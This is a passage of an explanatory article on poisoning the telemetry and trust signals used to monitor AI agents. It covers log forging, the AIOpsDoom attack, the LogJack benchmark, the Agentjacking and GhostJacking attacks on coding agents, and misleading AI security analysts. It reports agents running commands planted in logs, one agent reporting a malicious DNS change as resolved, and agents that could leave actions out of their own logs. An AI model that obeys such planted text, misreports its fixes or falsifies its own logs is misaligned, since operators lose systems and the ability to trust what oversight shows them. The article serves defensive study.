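# Telemetry poisoning and spoofed trust signals in the monitoring of AI agents

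## What agent monitors read and who can write it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools to do things like search a database, run code, send an email or move money. The people responsible for an agent seldom watch it work. They read records of what it did, or have a fixed rule or another model check them, and use them to decide whether the agent works properly and how much to let it do. In telemetry poisoning, an attacker plants, alters, suppresses or floods monitoring data so that people or automated monitors reach a false conclusion. Closely related attacks forge the identity documents, badges and ratings that persuade people to rely on an agent.

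None of this requires a flaw in the model. Every record has a writer, the component that created it and could have created a different record or none. A reader who doesn't know which component wrote a record has little basis for judging how reliable it is.

### The records

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent has one tool for looking up orders, one for paying refunds and one for sending email.

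Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for producing and moving such data, divides it into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message, such as a line stating that the refund tool paid £40 on order 4471 at 14:02. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as refunds per hour. A trace follows one request through every component that handled it. It consists of spans, each of which records a single operation, its timing and descriptive fields called attributes. One customer's complaint might produce a trace with four spans: a model call, an order lookup, a refund and an email. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out how to record calls to agents in this form. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*,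 still marked as in development, does the same for model calls, which end in either a response or a request for a tool.

An alert is a notice that a rule sends when telemetry meets some condition. For example, a rule might page an engineer if refunds pass fifty in an hour. An observability system is the set of tools that collect, store and query telemetry and raise alerts from it. An agent monitor is the person, rule or model that judges the agent from these records.

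A trust signal is any record that someone uses to decide whether to rely on an agent, and it often comes from outside the running system. The refund agent might have an identity document naming the company that operates it or a 4.8-star rating in an agent marketplace, or it might attach a confidence score to each decision.

### The path of one record

A £40 refund takes place at the payment service, but the record of it usually begins in the agent's own software.

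*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), for example, describes a logging framework that replaces each public method of the agent with a wrapper when the program starts. The wrapper writes a "start" event with the method's name, a summary of the arguments and the time, then runs the original method. If the method returns, the wrapper writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, it writes an "error" event and passes the failure on. If the model's output contains a marked-off section of reasoning, the framework logs that separately. It also patches common libraries for web requests and databases so that they emit their own spans.

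Two things about this design matter to an attacker. The wrapper lives in the same process as the agent, and since AgentTrace installs itself by swapping out methods at runtime, other code in that process can swap them again. Also, a "complete" event establishes only that the method returned without an error. If a compromised refund tool pays £400 and returns "£40, ok", AgentTrace makes a faithful record of a false answer. AlSayyad and colleagues do have the framework check every record against a fixed schema as it writes it, but a schema check concerns form, and a well-formed lie passes. (Their paper presents a design. It reports no test against an adversary.)

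In a multi-agent system, more than one agent writes the telemetry. Honeycomb, an observability software vendor, advises that when one agent hands work to another, the calling agent should write the span for the handoff and the called agent should write the spans for its own model and tool calls. A single trace can therefore contain accurate spans from the calling agent and fabricated spans from the called agent.

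The process sends the record to a collector. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* describes a typical one, the OpenTelemetry Collector, as a pipeline of receivers, processors and exporters. Receivers take data in, typically by listening on a network port. Processors then work on it in sequence and can add or remove attributes, drop records, or generate new ones. Exporters each send a copy of the result onward. Operators use processors, for example, to strip out private data or to save money by keeping only a sample of traces. But anyone who can edit the collector's configuration can also use them to rewrite or discard any record in transit. Unless the operator restricts access to the port, any program that can reach it can submit its own records. Operators may also let the collector push settings back to the instrumented program, including the proportion of traces to keep. An intruder in the collector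 could then reduce what the program records.

The network that carries logs to the monitor is also a weak point. Syslog, the old Unix logging system, traditionally sent messages over UDP, a protocol that doesn't confirm delivery. Linux Magazine pointed out that a misconfigured firewall can then drop messages without warning, and that an outsider can inject forged ones fairly easily. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) specifies an extension that authenticates the sender and detects missing messages. The tamper-evident logs now available for agents are a later, related technique.

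The records then go into a store, usually a database that the operator or a vendor runs. Its administrators, and anyone who steals their credentials, can change or delete entries. An alert rule then runs over the stored data, and an attacker can edit the rule instead of the entries. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone redefining success from the web status code 200, which means "OK", to 404, which means "not found". The computed success rate would then be wrong even though the records were accurate.

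Operators seldom see the record itself, because dashboards condense it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a trace viewer that collapses a chain of tool calls into one harmless-looking line, which an operator reads and never expands. If the chain runs across several agents, there may be no single expanded view that shows all of it. The paper also describes an approval screen on which "Schedule follow-up emails" stands for five separate tool calls, one of them a query over 50,000 customer records. These examples deserve some caution because they are scenarios rather than incidents, and a language model generated the paper's first list of threats, which experts then reviewed. Still, they will seem plausible to anyone who has used a monitoring dashboard, and they imply that the designer of a summary has some of the same power over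 what operators see as the writer of the log.

### Log forging

Outsiders were writing false log entries long before there were agents to monitor. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, dates from 2006 and derives from a 2005 taxonomy. In its example, a web application expects a number and, if a visitor submits a word instead, logs a warning that quotes the word. An attacker submits a word followed by an encoded line break and a second line in the format of a normal entry. The log then contains the real warning, followed by a false entry saying that a user logged out. The application writes both entries, so the attacker needs neither a password nor access to the log.

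OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, describes how a crafted username can make failed logins look successful in the audit log, which can frame an innocent user. MITRE adds that an attacker can skew statistics, corrupt the log file so that automatic tools can't process it, or exploit a bug in the program that processes it.

One of MITRE's references is "The night the log was forged", a Unix anecdote by Alec Muffet. A systems administrator who had gone back to college wanted revenge on an obnoxious fellow student. Any user on that machine could write to the operators' console, so he ran a script that printed fake warnings there, saying that the student was repeatedly trying and failing to gain administrator rights. Then he printed a fake message saying that the student had succeeded. The operators pulled the plug on the machine and shouted at the student for half an hour.

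The standard remedy is to treat input as hostile. The application should accept only values of the expected form and encode what it writes so that a line break inside a value can't start a new entry. This works because a forged entry needs special characters to pass for a separate one. It is much less effective against an attacker who puts misleading words inside a genuine entry.

### Who the attacker is, and what each can do

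Attackers differ mainly in where they stand along the path.

The weakest position is that of an outsider whose input ends up in telemetry. The forger in MITRE's example is in this position, as is anyone who sends a request to a service that an agent looks after. The sample attributes in OpenTelemetry's primer include the query string of the web address and the browser's description of itself, both of which the sender of the request chooses. Telemetry injection is the placing of false material in telemetry through ordinary requests like this. The outsider usually can't delete anything, and can't choose which program writes the entry.

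An attacker who controls the agent or its harness (the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its log) can falsify a record before anyone else has a copy, so logs written by the agent's own software are hard to trust. The attacker might be an intruder, a dishonest operator, or the agent itself if it can run code on the machine where the harness runs.

An attacker who controls the collector or the store can tamper with the records of every agent that reports there. However, both come later in the telemetry path, and the attacker can't tamper with copies that have already been sent elsewhere.

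The last position needs no access to the monitored system. Someone who can create identities or ratings in bulk can fabricate the trust signals about an agent. Zhang and colleagues imagine a travel agent that learns from user feedback and a botnet that gives it five stars only when it books with a fraudulent provider. Each rating enters through the proper channel but falsely implies that a real customer gave it.

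An attacker can do five things to a record. The table gives an example of each from the refund agent, and the access that would normally be enough to do it.

| Action | Example | Access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | A forged entry reports that a manager approved a refund | Sending input that the application logs without encoding it |
| Alter | A stored entry for £400 now reads £40 | Write access to the harness's log file, the collector or the store |
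| Omit | The harness skips the log call for one refund | Control of the harness, or of a collector rule that drops records |
| Delay | The alert about refund volume arrives after the money has gone | Control of any step on the path |
| Flood | Thousands of trivial errors bury one that matters | Sending enough traffic |

These overlap, since a flood can overload a collector and so delay or lose genuine records. According to OpenTelemetry's description of its Collector, if one processor blocks, the receiver feeding it can stop handling new data, which also holds up every other pipeline attached to that receiver. Delay gets less attention than it should, probably because a late record looks normal to anyone who examines it a week later. A flood can also affect people directly. Nguyen and colleagues describe attackers who time a dangerous request for when reviewers face so many approvals that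 they click through them without reading.

### When the reader is a language model

A person who finds an odd sentence in a log will usually wonder how it got there. A language model might carry it out.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where a language model is likely to read them while doing some other task. The attack works because the harness joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the tools' results into one body of text. The operator intends some of that text as commands and the rest as material to work on, but the model cannot reliably enforce the boundary. When it treats the attacker's text as a command, it acts with the agent's permissions, which the attacker never had. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent searches a mailbox and retrieves a message, disguised as a technical notice, that contains an instruction to delete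 a project folder.

One suggested defense is to watch for tool output that shifts from data to imperative language. This is a reasonable signal when the tool should return a price or a date, but it is less useful for telemetry, because error messages routinely include instructions to restart a service, install a package or change a setting. Encoding line breaks doesn't help much either, since an attacker can plant text inside a single well-formed field without using special characters.

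An AI system may read telemetry, for instance to repair a failing service or sort security alerts, or it may be the subject of telemetry that people or programs read to find out how it has behaved. When the AI is the reader, the attacker is typically an outsider, and the damage comes from what the deceived system then does. When the AI is the subject, the people best placed to falsify the records may be the agent's own operators, or the agent may falsify them itself, and the damage is that overseers trust something they shouldn't. The two cases are easily confused but need different defences. Filtering hostile text out of logs protects an AI reader, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaving its worst action out of its own log.

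Some systems fall under both. Zhang and colleagues describe a coding agent that picks software libraries by the success rates recorded in its own past work. An attacker feeds in false failures for a sound library and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent begins recommending the malicious one to its users.

### MAESTRO

By early 2025, security writers had listed the problem among the threats to AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) on 6 February 2025. It introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a framework for building threat models, which are structured inventories of what could go wrong in a system and who could cause it. Huang argued that older frameworks, such as Microsoft's STRIDE, left out the risks that come from autonomy, machine learning and interaction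 between agents. MAESTRO splits an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model at the bottom to the marketplace of agents at the top, and lists threats for each.

The fifth layer, evaluation and observability, includes "Poisoning Observability Data", which Huang defines as manipulating the data fed into an AI system's monitoring to hide incidents and mask malicious activity. He also lists malicious code inside the monitoring tools, and agents built to avoid triggering alerts. These threats all involve the monitoring of AI systems. The sixth layer, security and compliance, includes threats to AI that does the monitoring, where attackers corrupt the operational data of AI security agents so that they misjudge threats. The top layer includes false ratings, impersonated agents and tampered registries.

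Huang's definition covers concealment but leaves out invented faults and forged approvals. MAESTRO also gives each threat only about a sentence, with no incidents or measurements, so it is good evidence that practitioners had recognised the danger but no evidence of how often it occurs. A year later, Zhang and colleagues proposed more specific checks for what they call telemetry tampering: comparing the events a client emitted with those the analytics system received, looking for a single source that accounts for most of the bad results, and auditing changes to the scoring rules. The comparison would expose tampering in transit, but it would miss false events emitted by the client because the two sets would match.

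## False faults and hidden instructions in the telemetry of agents that repair systems

Operations teams have begun to use AI agents to diagnose and repair failing IT systems, a practice the industry calls AIOps, for "AI for IT operations". An AIOps agent starts work when an alert fires, when someone files a ticket, or on a schedule. It queries logs, metrics and traces over several rounds and often runs commands on the affected machines, for instance to check a program's version. It then submits a diagnosis and a remedy. Depending on the company, an engineer, the agent itself or a second agent carries out the remedy.

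The agent reads text that strangers can write, and it may also have permission to reconfigure the company's servers. An outsider who can't log in to those servers can still use that text to try to get the agent to change them.

Researchers had seen a version of this coming. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) described an attacker who acts on machines it already controls in order to bias what a learning-based network defender observes. An attacker with that much access has other options, though. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), showed that a public website can be enough. (They presented the paper at USENIX Security, an academic conference, and an extended version dates from August 2025.)

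### From a failed request to a harmful repair

Pasquini and colleagues built a tool, AIOpsDoom, that automates the attack. They assume the attacker can use the target's public interface but has no special rights and doesn't know what the target logs or which model reads the logs. Their worked example uses SocialNet, a sample social network made of more than twenty small services, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

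The tool first explores the site from outside, listing the pages and forms that accept input and identifying the software behind them. The attacker uses this information to choose a harmful repair that would look ordinary on that system, such as rolling the database back to an old version with a known security hole.

Next, the tool sends requests that are bound to fail, such as one to follow a user who doesn't exist. Developers usually log the input that caused an error because engineers need it to diagnose the problem. The attacker puts a misleading sentence where the user's name should be, and the application copies it into a genuine error entry. The usual protections against forged entries don't stop this technique, called telemetry injection, because the application itself writes the entry.

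The bad requests that plant the text also activate the agent. In the test setup, an alert sends the agent to the logs when a site returns more than 100 errors in 60 seconds, and the burst of requests is usually large enough to trigger it. The attacker therefore wants to set off an alert, which intruders normally try to avoid.

The agent then investigates. In the SocialNet example, it queried metrics four times before opening the web server's log, where the planted text blamed the errors on an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a new software source. The agent accepted both the diagnosis and the fix. In a real attack, the attacker would control the software source, so the apparently routine upgrade would deliver the attacker's code.

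The agent also looked up the exact version of the web server and put it in the diagnosis, although the planted text hadn't included it. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add details like this. A conscientious engineer would do the same, but the added detail makes the false diagnosis harder to catch, because a reviewer who checks the version number will find it correct.

### Adversarial reward-hacking

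Reward hacking is an AI system's tendency to take a shortcut that scores well on its stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. The shortcut is normally an unintended flaw, but in what Pasquini and colleagues call adversarial reward-hacking, an attacker plants it. An AIOps agent's objective is to find the cause of a fault and a fix for it, so the attacker puts a false cause and a fix in the telemetry for the agent to find.

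The planted text contains a plausible explanation of the incident and a remedy that would make sense if the explanation were true. The explanation can match the incident closely because the attacker caused the incident. For example, if the explanation is that a faulty server is causing missing pages, the agent will find many requests for missing pages.

A classic prompt injection is meant to make a model abandon its task and do something else. Adversarial reward-hacking leaves the task unchanged but corrupts the evidence, so an agent that accepts the text still reasons as if it were repairing the system.

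To measure how much the false explanation mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with ten stock injection phrases, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions, and kept the harmful remedy. They ran each phrase three times on the combination of application, agent and model that they had found easiest to attack, with the model's optional safeguards off. None of the attacks succeeded. The agent identified the log entries as malicious and proposed countermeasures in 53.6% of runs, and it ignored the entries in most of the rest.

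This shows that a tailored false diagnosis works far better than a stock phrase, but not that agents resist explicit instructions in general. Several of the ten phrases came from chatbot jailbreaks, with references to novels and role-playing games, and would look bizarre in a server log. The successful text also contained a command, but it gave the agent a reason to carry it out.

### Success rates and filters

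The main experiment covered all 36 combinations of three sample applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies. The models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version). The remedies were adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, and weakening a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues ran each combination five times, for 180 trials, and counted an attack as successful when the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. They used a third OpenAI model, o4-mini, to judge whether the remedies matched, and found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

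The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, with rates of 97% on SocialNet, 92% on an online shop and 82% on a hotel booking site. (The paper's breakdown of failures lists 13 failed runs on the hotel site, which would put the rate there nearer 78%.) The hotel site was hardest to attack because an attacker could plant only a web address in a trace, and URL encoding garbles ordinary sentences. The shop result is more worrying in one respect, because the attack nearly always worked even though every hundred requests produced only about 5.5 poisoned entries, against 75 on SocialNet.

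The attacks succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% of the time against GPT-4.1. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that smarter models are safer, but two models from one company are weak evidence for a trend. GPT-4.1 sometimes detected that the log entries looked broken and had no good reason to contain repair advice. But even in the more elaborate of the two agent designs, it accepted the attacker's remedy 82% of the time.

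The attack also works without an alert. In a smaller test, the agent inspected each system on its own schedule, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

The 90% measures what the agent proposed, not the chance of a successful break-in, since at some companies an engineer could reject the proposal. The tests also differed from a real outage because the applications had no faults at the start, so the planted cause had no true cause to compete with. In a real outage, an agent would have better evidence to follow, though it might also have to read more errors in less time.

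Pasquini and colleagues then put three prompt injection detectors between the telemetry and the agent: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and an academic system called DataSentinel. The first two missed every planted text, and DataSentinel caught 15% of them. None raised a false alarm on clean input. Their makers built them to recognise attempts to override a model, and a false diagnosis doesn't look like such an attempt.

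### AIOpsShield

Detectors couldn't distinguish a planted diagnosis from a genuine error message, so Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a defence that removes everything an outsider could have written, whether or not it looks hostile.

Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends the same kind of malformed requests as the attack tool, but with a unique harmless marker in place of the false diagnosis. It then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field that contains it. For each kind of entry it finds, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts. A program then checks that the template works and returns it to the model for correction if it doesn't.

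Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield sits between it and the telemetry. When an entry matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces the untrusted value with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors, but not what that user typed. The original entries remain in the store for people to read.

The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. Pasquini and colleagues then reran their attacks, and none succeeded.

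That is a good result, but the test was easy. AIOpsShield finds untrusted fields with the attack tool's own crawler and request generator, so the attack was likely to try only fields that the defence had already found. A harder test would use an attacker who knows how AIOpsShield works and looks for a field it missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders would have the advantage there because they can read their own source code. That seems fair for a careful team with a stable product, but a team that changes its software every day will also change its log messages and would have to keep updating the templates.

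They also checked whether the agent could still do its job. An agent running GPT-4.1 attempted 12 diagnosis and repair tasks three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not have revealed any loss. The 12 tasks also involved only two faults, a missing database user and a wrongly configured port, and neither is caused by what a customer typed. If a service crashes whenever someone enters an apostrophe in their surname, an agent that sees only "User#12" will struggle to work out why.

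AIOpsShield has no effect on other inputs to the agent. An attacker who can install a malicious tool in the agent's toolbox, or tamper with the software the agent depends on, can bypass the templates.

### LogJack

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* tested two models from one company. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested a simpler attack on eight models from seven providers. Harsh Shah works at Amazon but did this research independently. His benchmark has 42 documents of the kind a cloud debugging agent reads, including application logs, error reports and software build output. Ten are harmless controls, and the other 32 contain a planted command. In six of those, the command would run the attacker's own code.

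Some of the planted commands have a crude override marker. Others are disguised as the company's own repair instructions, with a made-up procedure number, and a third group is split across lines or buried in structured data. Shah placed the documents in real cloud storage and gave each model tools to read them and run commands, whereas Pasquini and colleagues attacked a running application. The harness intercepted every command before it could take effect.

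Shah tried three versions of the agent's standing instructions. The active version said that the agent could investigate and fix problems. The passive version added that it should report its findings and not carry out any fixes. The encouraged version told it to carry out any fix it identified. Each model read each document five times under each version, for 160 attack trials per model per version.

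In the table, "exact command" means the first dangerous command the model issued matched the planted one word for word. "Any dangerous command" also counts commands the model composed itself. The last column comes from 50 trials per model on the harmless controls.

| Model (year of release) | Exact command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Exact command, passive | Dangerous command on harmless logs, active |
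|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next (2026) | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B (2025) | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

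The last column helps to explain the first. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials without an attacker. Some of these commands may have repeated repairs that a resolved incident report described as already done. Such a model treats operational text as instructions, and connecting it to a production system would be risky even if every log were accurate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 31 of 160 trials on poisoned logs it ran a different dangerous command that it came up with itself. It ran no dangerous commands in its trials on harmless logs, so the planted text probably had an effect. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on poisoned ones, so much of its 15.6% rate may be unrelated to the attack. However, in about 14 trials it copied the planted command exactly, which was clearly a result of the attack.

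Models that recognised an attack did not always resist it. Opus flagged an injection in 128 of its 160 trials and Sonnet in 115, but of the two, only Opus ever executed a planted command. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that a command was suspicious and removed the web address that would have sent data to the attacker, but ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system.

In all five trials, GPT-4o refused a command labelled as a system override but obeyed one that cited a fictitious procedure. Devstral explained its obedience by saying that the logs documented the resolution. This complicates the finding that explicit instructions fail against AIOps agents, because they can work well if they look like the company's own paperwork.

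Shah also scanned the documents with filters from the large cloud providers. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32, the one with the blatant override marker. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless control. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail doesn't inspect what tools return to an agent, so it couldn't catch any. Shah reports that the filters detected the same planted text when he submitted it without the surrounding log, so the timestamps, service names and stack traces seem to have been enough to hide it.

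He reported the failure to Google, which replied that bypasses of its AI guardrails are "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". He also filed a report with Microsoft.

The benchmark has weaknesses, most of which Shah acknowledges. He wrote all the documents himself and used unvalidated text patterns to identify dangerous commands. He also let the agent run any command, which many companies wouldn't allow. His percentages are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and are a poor guide to how often a production agent would fail.

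### Agentjacking

Two months later, Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against rogue AI agents, reported similar attacks on commercial products. The company has an interest in making the problem look severe. Its reports are less detailed than the academic work, but they concern software that developers use every day.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. A website that uses Sentry includes a key in its public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The key can only be used to submit reports, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. Anyone can copy the key and use it to submit a fake error.

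Tenet's fake error included a section formatted like Sentry's advice for fixing a problem. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It then ran the recommended command, which downloaded and executed a package that Tenet controlled. The package ran with the developer's permissions, so a malicious version could have stolen passwords and cloud credentials.

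Tenet named the attack Agentjacking and called it a new class of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* likened it to indirect prompt injection, which is a better description. Its novelty is how little the attacker needs. With Sentry, an outsider writes the whole report, whereas in AIOpsDoom the outsider has to provoke an error and hope that the application logs the right field.

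The evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory is unclear. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, it succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests against three popular coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. To be vulnerable, an organisation would also need an agent that reads Sentry and can run commands. In its own summary, Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on fake errors "in controlled testing", then reports confirmed execution at organisations of every size up to the Fortune 500. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes this as test code running at more than 100 companies. Both accounts trace back to Tenet. It seems likely that agents at some real companies ran the code, but the number is uncertain, and nobody has reported that criminals have used the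 method.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to make a fundamental fix, calling the problem "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. An attacker can get around such a filter by rewording the report. Sentry's position is more understandable than it first sounds, because its product depends on accepting error reports from browsers that it can't authenticate, and a fake report looks the same as a real one.

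### GhostJacking

On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference, Tenet presented a second set of attacks under the name GhostJacking. One of them uses Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large share of the web. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a request, it records details of the request exactly as the sender wrote them. An attacker can therefore get a false security finding into the firewall's records by writing it in one of those details and sending a request that the firewall is certain to block.

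SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how an analyst in Tenet's demonstration then asked a Cursor agent to review the blocked requests. The firewall had worked as intended, but its logs of those requests carried the attack to the agent. The agent had permission to change the company's DNS records, which direct web and email traffic for a domain, and it tried to fix the false finding by pointing them at the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, it then reported the issue as resolved.

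A second attack used Datadog, a monitoring service. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for submitting data to it, planted a fake urgent alert, and got Claude Code to run a command that stole cloud credentials. The third attack used Sentry again. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read a fake error and adopted the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent that would have read the error report anyway now received the fix as another agent's analysis, and ran the code.

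Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that never ran a planted command in LogJack. If that figure comes from ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%, still far above zero.

The two tests differ in ways that could account for much of this. Shah wrote 32 documents and gave every model the same set. Tenet was trying to make an attack succeed, and it also showed how to improve one automatically by having one AI agent write attacks and another receive them. Each refusal revealed something about what wording would be accepted. Claude Code also puts the model inside a different harness with different instructions, and the analyst in Tenet's scenario had asked for help with the events that carried the attack. Nobody has run the two sets of texts under the same conditions, so the contribution of each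 factor is unknown. Still, the contrast suggests that a 0% benchmark score is a poor basis for choosing a model, because the score covers only the attacks in the benchmark and a real attacker can keep trying others.

Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. Tenet says the companies fixed what they could before the talk and accept that they can't close the underlying weakness at their end. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, fixed a separate flaw in its desktop application that Tenet had found during the research.

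Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure appears to be a count of customers, as 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. Tenet identified only 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them in the Fortune 500, and the takeover itself took place only in a demonstration.

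### Cleaning the telemetry or limiting its reader

The two broad ways to protect an agent that reads telemetry are to remove untrusted text before the agent sees it, as AIOpsShield does, and to restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

Cleaning works best when outsiders supply only small parts of records that the system otherwise writes itself. It would probably have stopped the Cloudflare attack, because an analyst rarely needs to know exactly how a blocked visitor described itself. It does little against Agentjacking, because the outsider supplies both the error message and the supporting detail in a Sentry report. A filter that removed everything an unauthenticated sender could have written would leave no report to investigate.

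Restricting the agent is a cruder measure, but it works better when the attacker finds new wording. Shah argues that an agent which can only read logs and describe resources can't run an attacker's code or grant anyone new privileges, whatever it reads. The restriction has to apply to the agent's tools. The passive condition in LogJack was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and Llama still executed planted commands in 30% of trials because it had the tools to do so.

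Such a sentence is still worth having, because it cut the rate for every other model to 2% or less. By contrast, The Next Web reports that telling agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop Agentjacking. The difference makes sense because a model can follow an instruction to execute nothing without working out which text to trust, which is the judgement these attacks defeat.

An agent that can't change anything is of limited use for repairs, so most proposals let it make changes with human approval. Shah suggests a fixed policy under which the harness permits reads automatically, requires human approval for changes, and blocks shell commands and changes to access rights. The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harness for cloud engineering that gives an agent a verified identity and a limited set of permitted actions. In evaluation, every run ended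 in a verified deployment or in a logged failure after a limited number of retries. This result is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but the evaluation didn't test the harness against poisoned telemetry.

Tenet recommends that operators block an agent's outbound network access by default and says that this alone stops the attacker's download, even though its title says that "nothing catches" Agentjacking. It has also released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that does this for Cursor and Claude Code and requires approval for every command. The network block would stop the Datadog and Sentry attacks, because both depend on fetching or sending something. It wouldn't stop the Cloudflare attack, in which the agent used an authorized tool to make a permitted change. To prevent that attack, the operator would have to remove the agent's permission to edit DNS records or have a person approve each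 edit.

None of these studies measured how often engineers approve a poisoned remedy, so the protection that approval gives is unknown. Engineers may be fooled, because AIOpsDoom aims for remedies that resemble common, valid fixes, and the agent adds accurate details that make them more convincing. The most successful remedy in the experiments, at 93%, was a downgrade to an earlier version, a step engineers often take when a new release causes problems. An engineer who sees only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against. Approval also takes time, during which the outage gets more expensive.

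*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey from May 2026, recommends checking each claim against other signals and independent measurements. This is sound advice, but in AIOpsDoom the metrics agree with the planted log entry because the attacker's requests produced both. A useful check has to test the supposed cause. If the diagnosis is that the web server can't handle current encryption settings, a person can test it by trying to open an encrypted connection to the server. An agent could run the same test before proposing anything, without new permissions.

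Cleaning the telemetry protects the agent's diagnosis, while restricting the agent protects the systems it could otherwise change. An operator who restricts an agent still has a use for cleaning. In Tenet's demonstration, Seer ran nothing itself, but it read a false report and passed on a false conclusion, and another agent with more power acted on it. Restrictions also give no protection when the attacker wants the agent to do nothing, for instance by dismissing an alert about a real intrusion.

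## Misleading AI analysts that triage security alerts

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Its main tool is a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when they match a rule for suspicious activity. There are far more alerts than attacks, so an analyst first triages them, looking briefly at each one and either closing it or escalating it for a full investigation. If the analyst closes an alert about a real attack, nobody may look at it again.

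Language models have started to do some of this work. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, study three of the tasks: labelling events as malicious or benign, summarising incidents, and recommending a response. Some systems give the model more freedom. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a benchmark in which an agent starts from a single alert and searches a live SIEM for evidence before it closes or escalates the alert. In a 2026 survey by the security company Mimecast, which IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks—not for humans, but AI* cites, 55% of organisations used AI for threat detection and real-time monitoring, up from 46% a year earlier. (Not all of that AI need be language models.)

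### Evidence that the attacker wrote

Suppose someone attacks an online shop by typing a database command into its search box, a technique called SQL injection. The web server logs the time and the sender's network address, which it determines itself, along with the page requested and the text identifying the browser, which the attacker wrote. The attacker can therefore use the same request to send a message to whoever reads the log.

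Other logs have similar fields, including the usernames in failed logins and the domain names a machine looks up. Pandey and Bhujang point out that an attacker who plants instructions in a web page has to hope the victim's model will retrieve that page, whereas a security operations center (SOC) collects hostile requests on purpose.

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at DEF CON 34, lists several aims the message can have: to suppress detections, trigger decoy investigations, direct the model's tool calls, or cause "denial of analysis", in which the model can't reach any conclusion.

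### Poisoning the Watchtower

Pandey and Bhujang (May 2026) assume an attacker who can send traffic to a public service but has no password and doesn't know the AI analyst's exact instructions. The analyst can't run commands, so the attacker can only corrupt what it reports.

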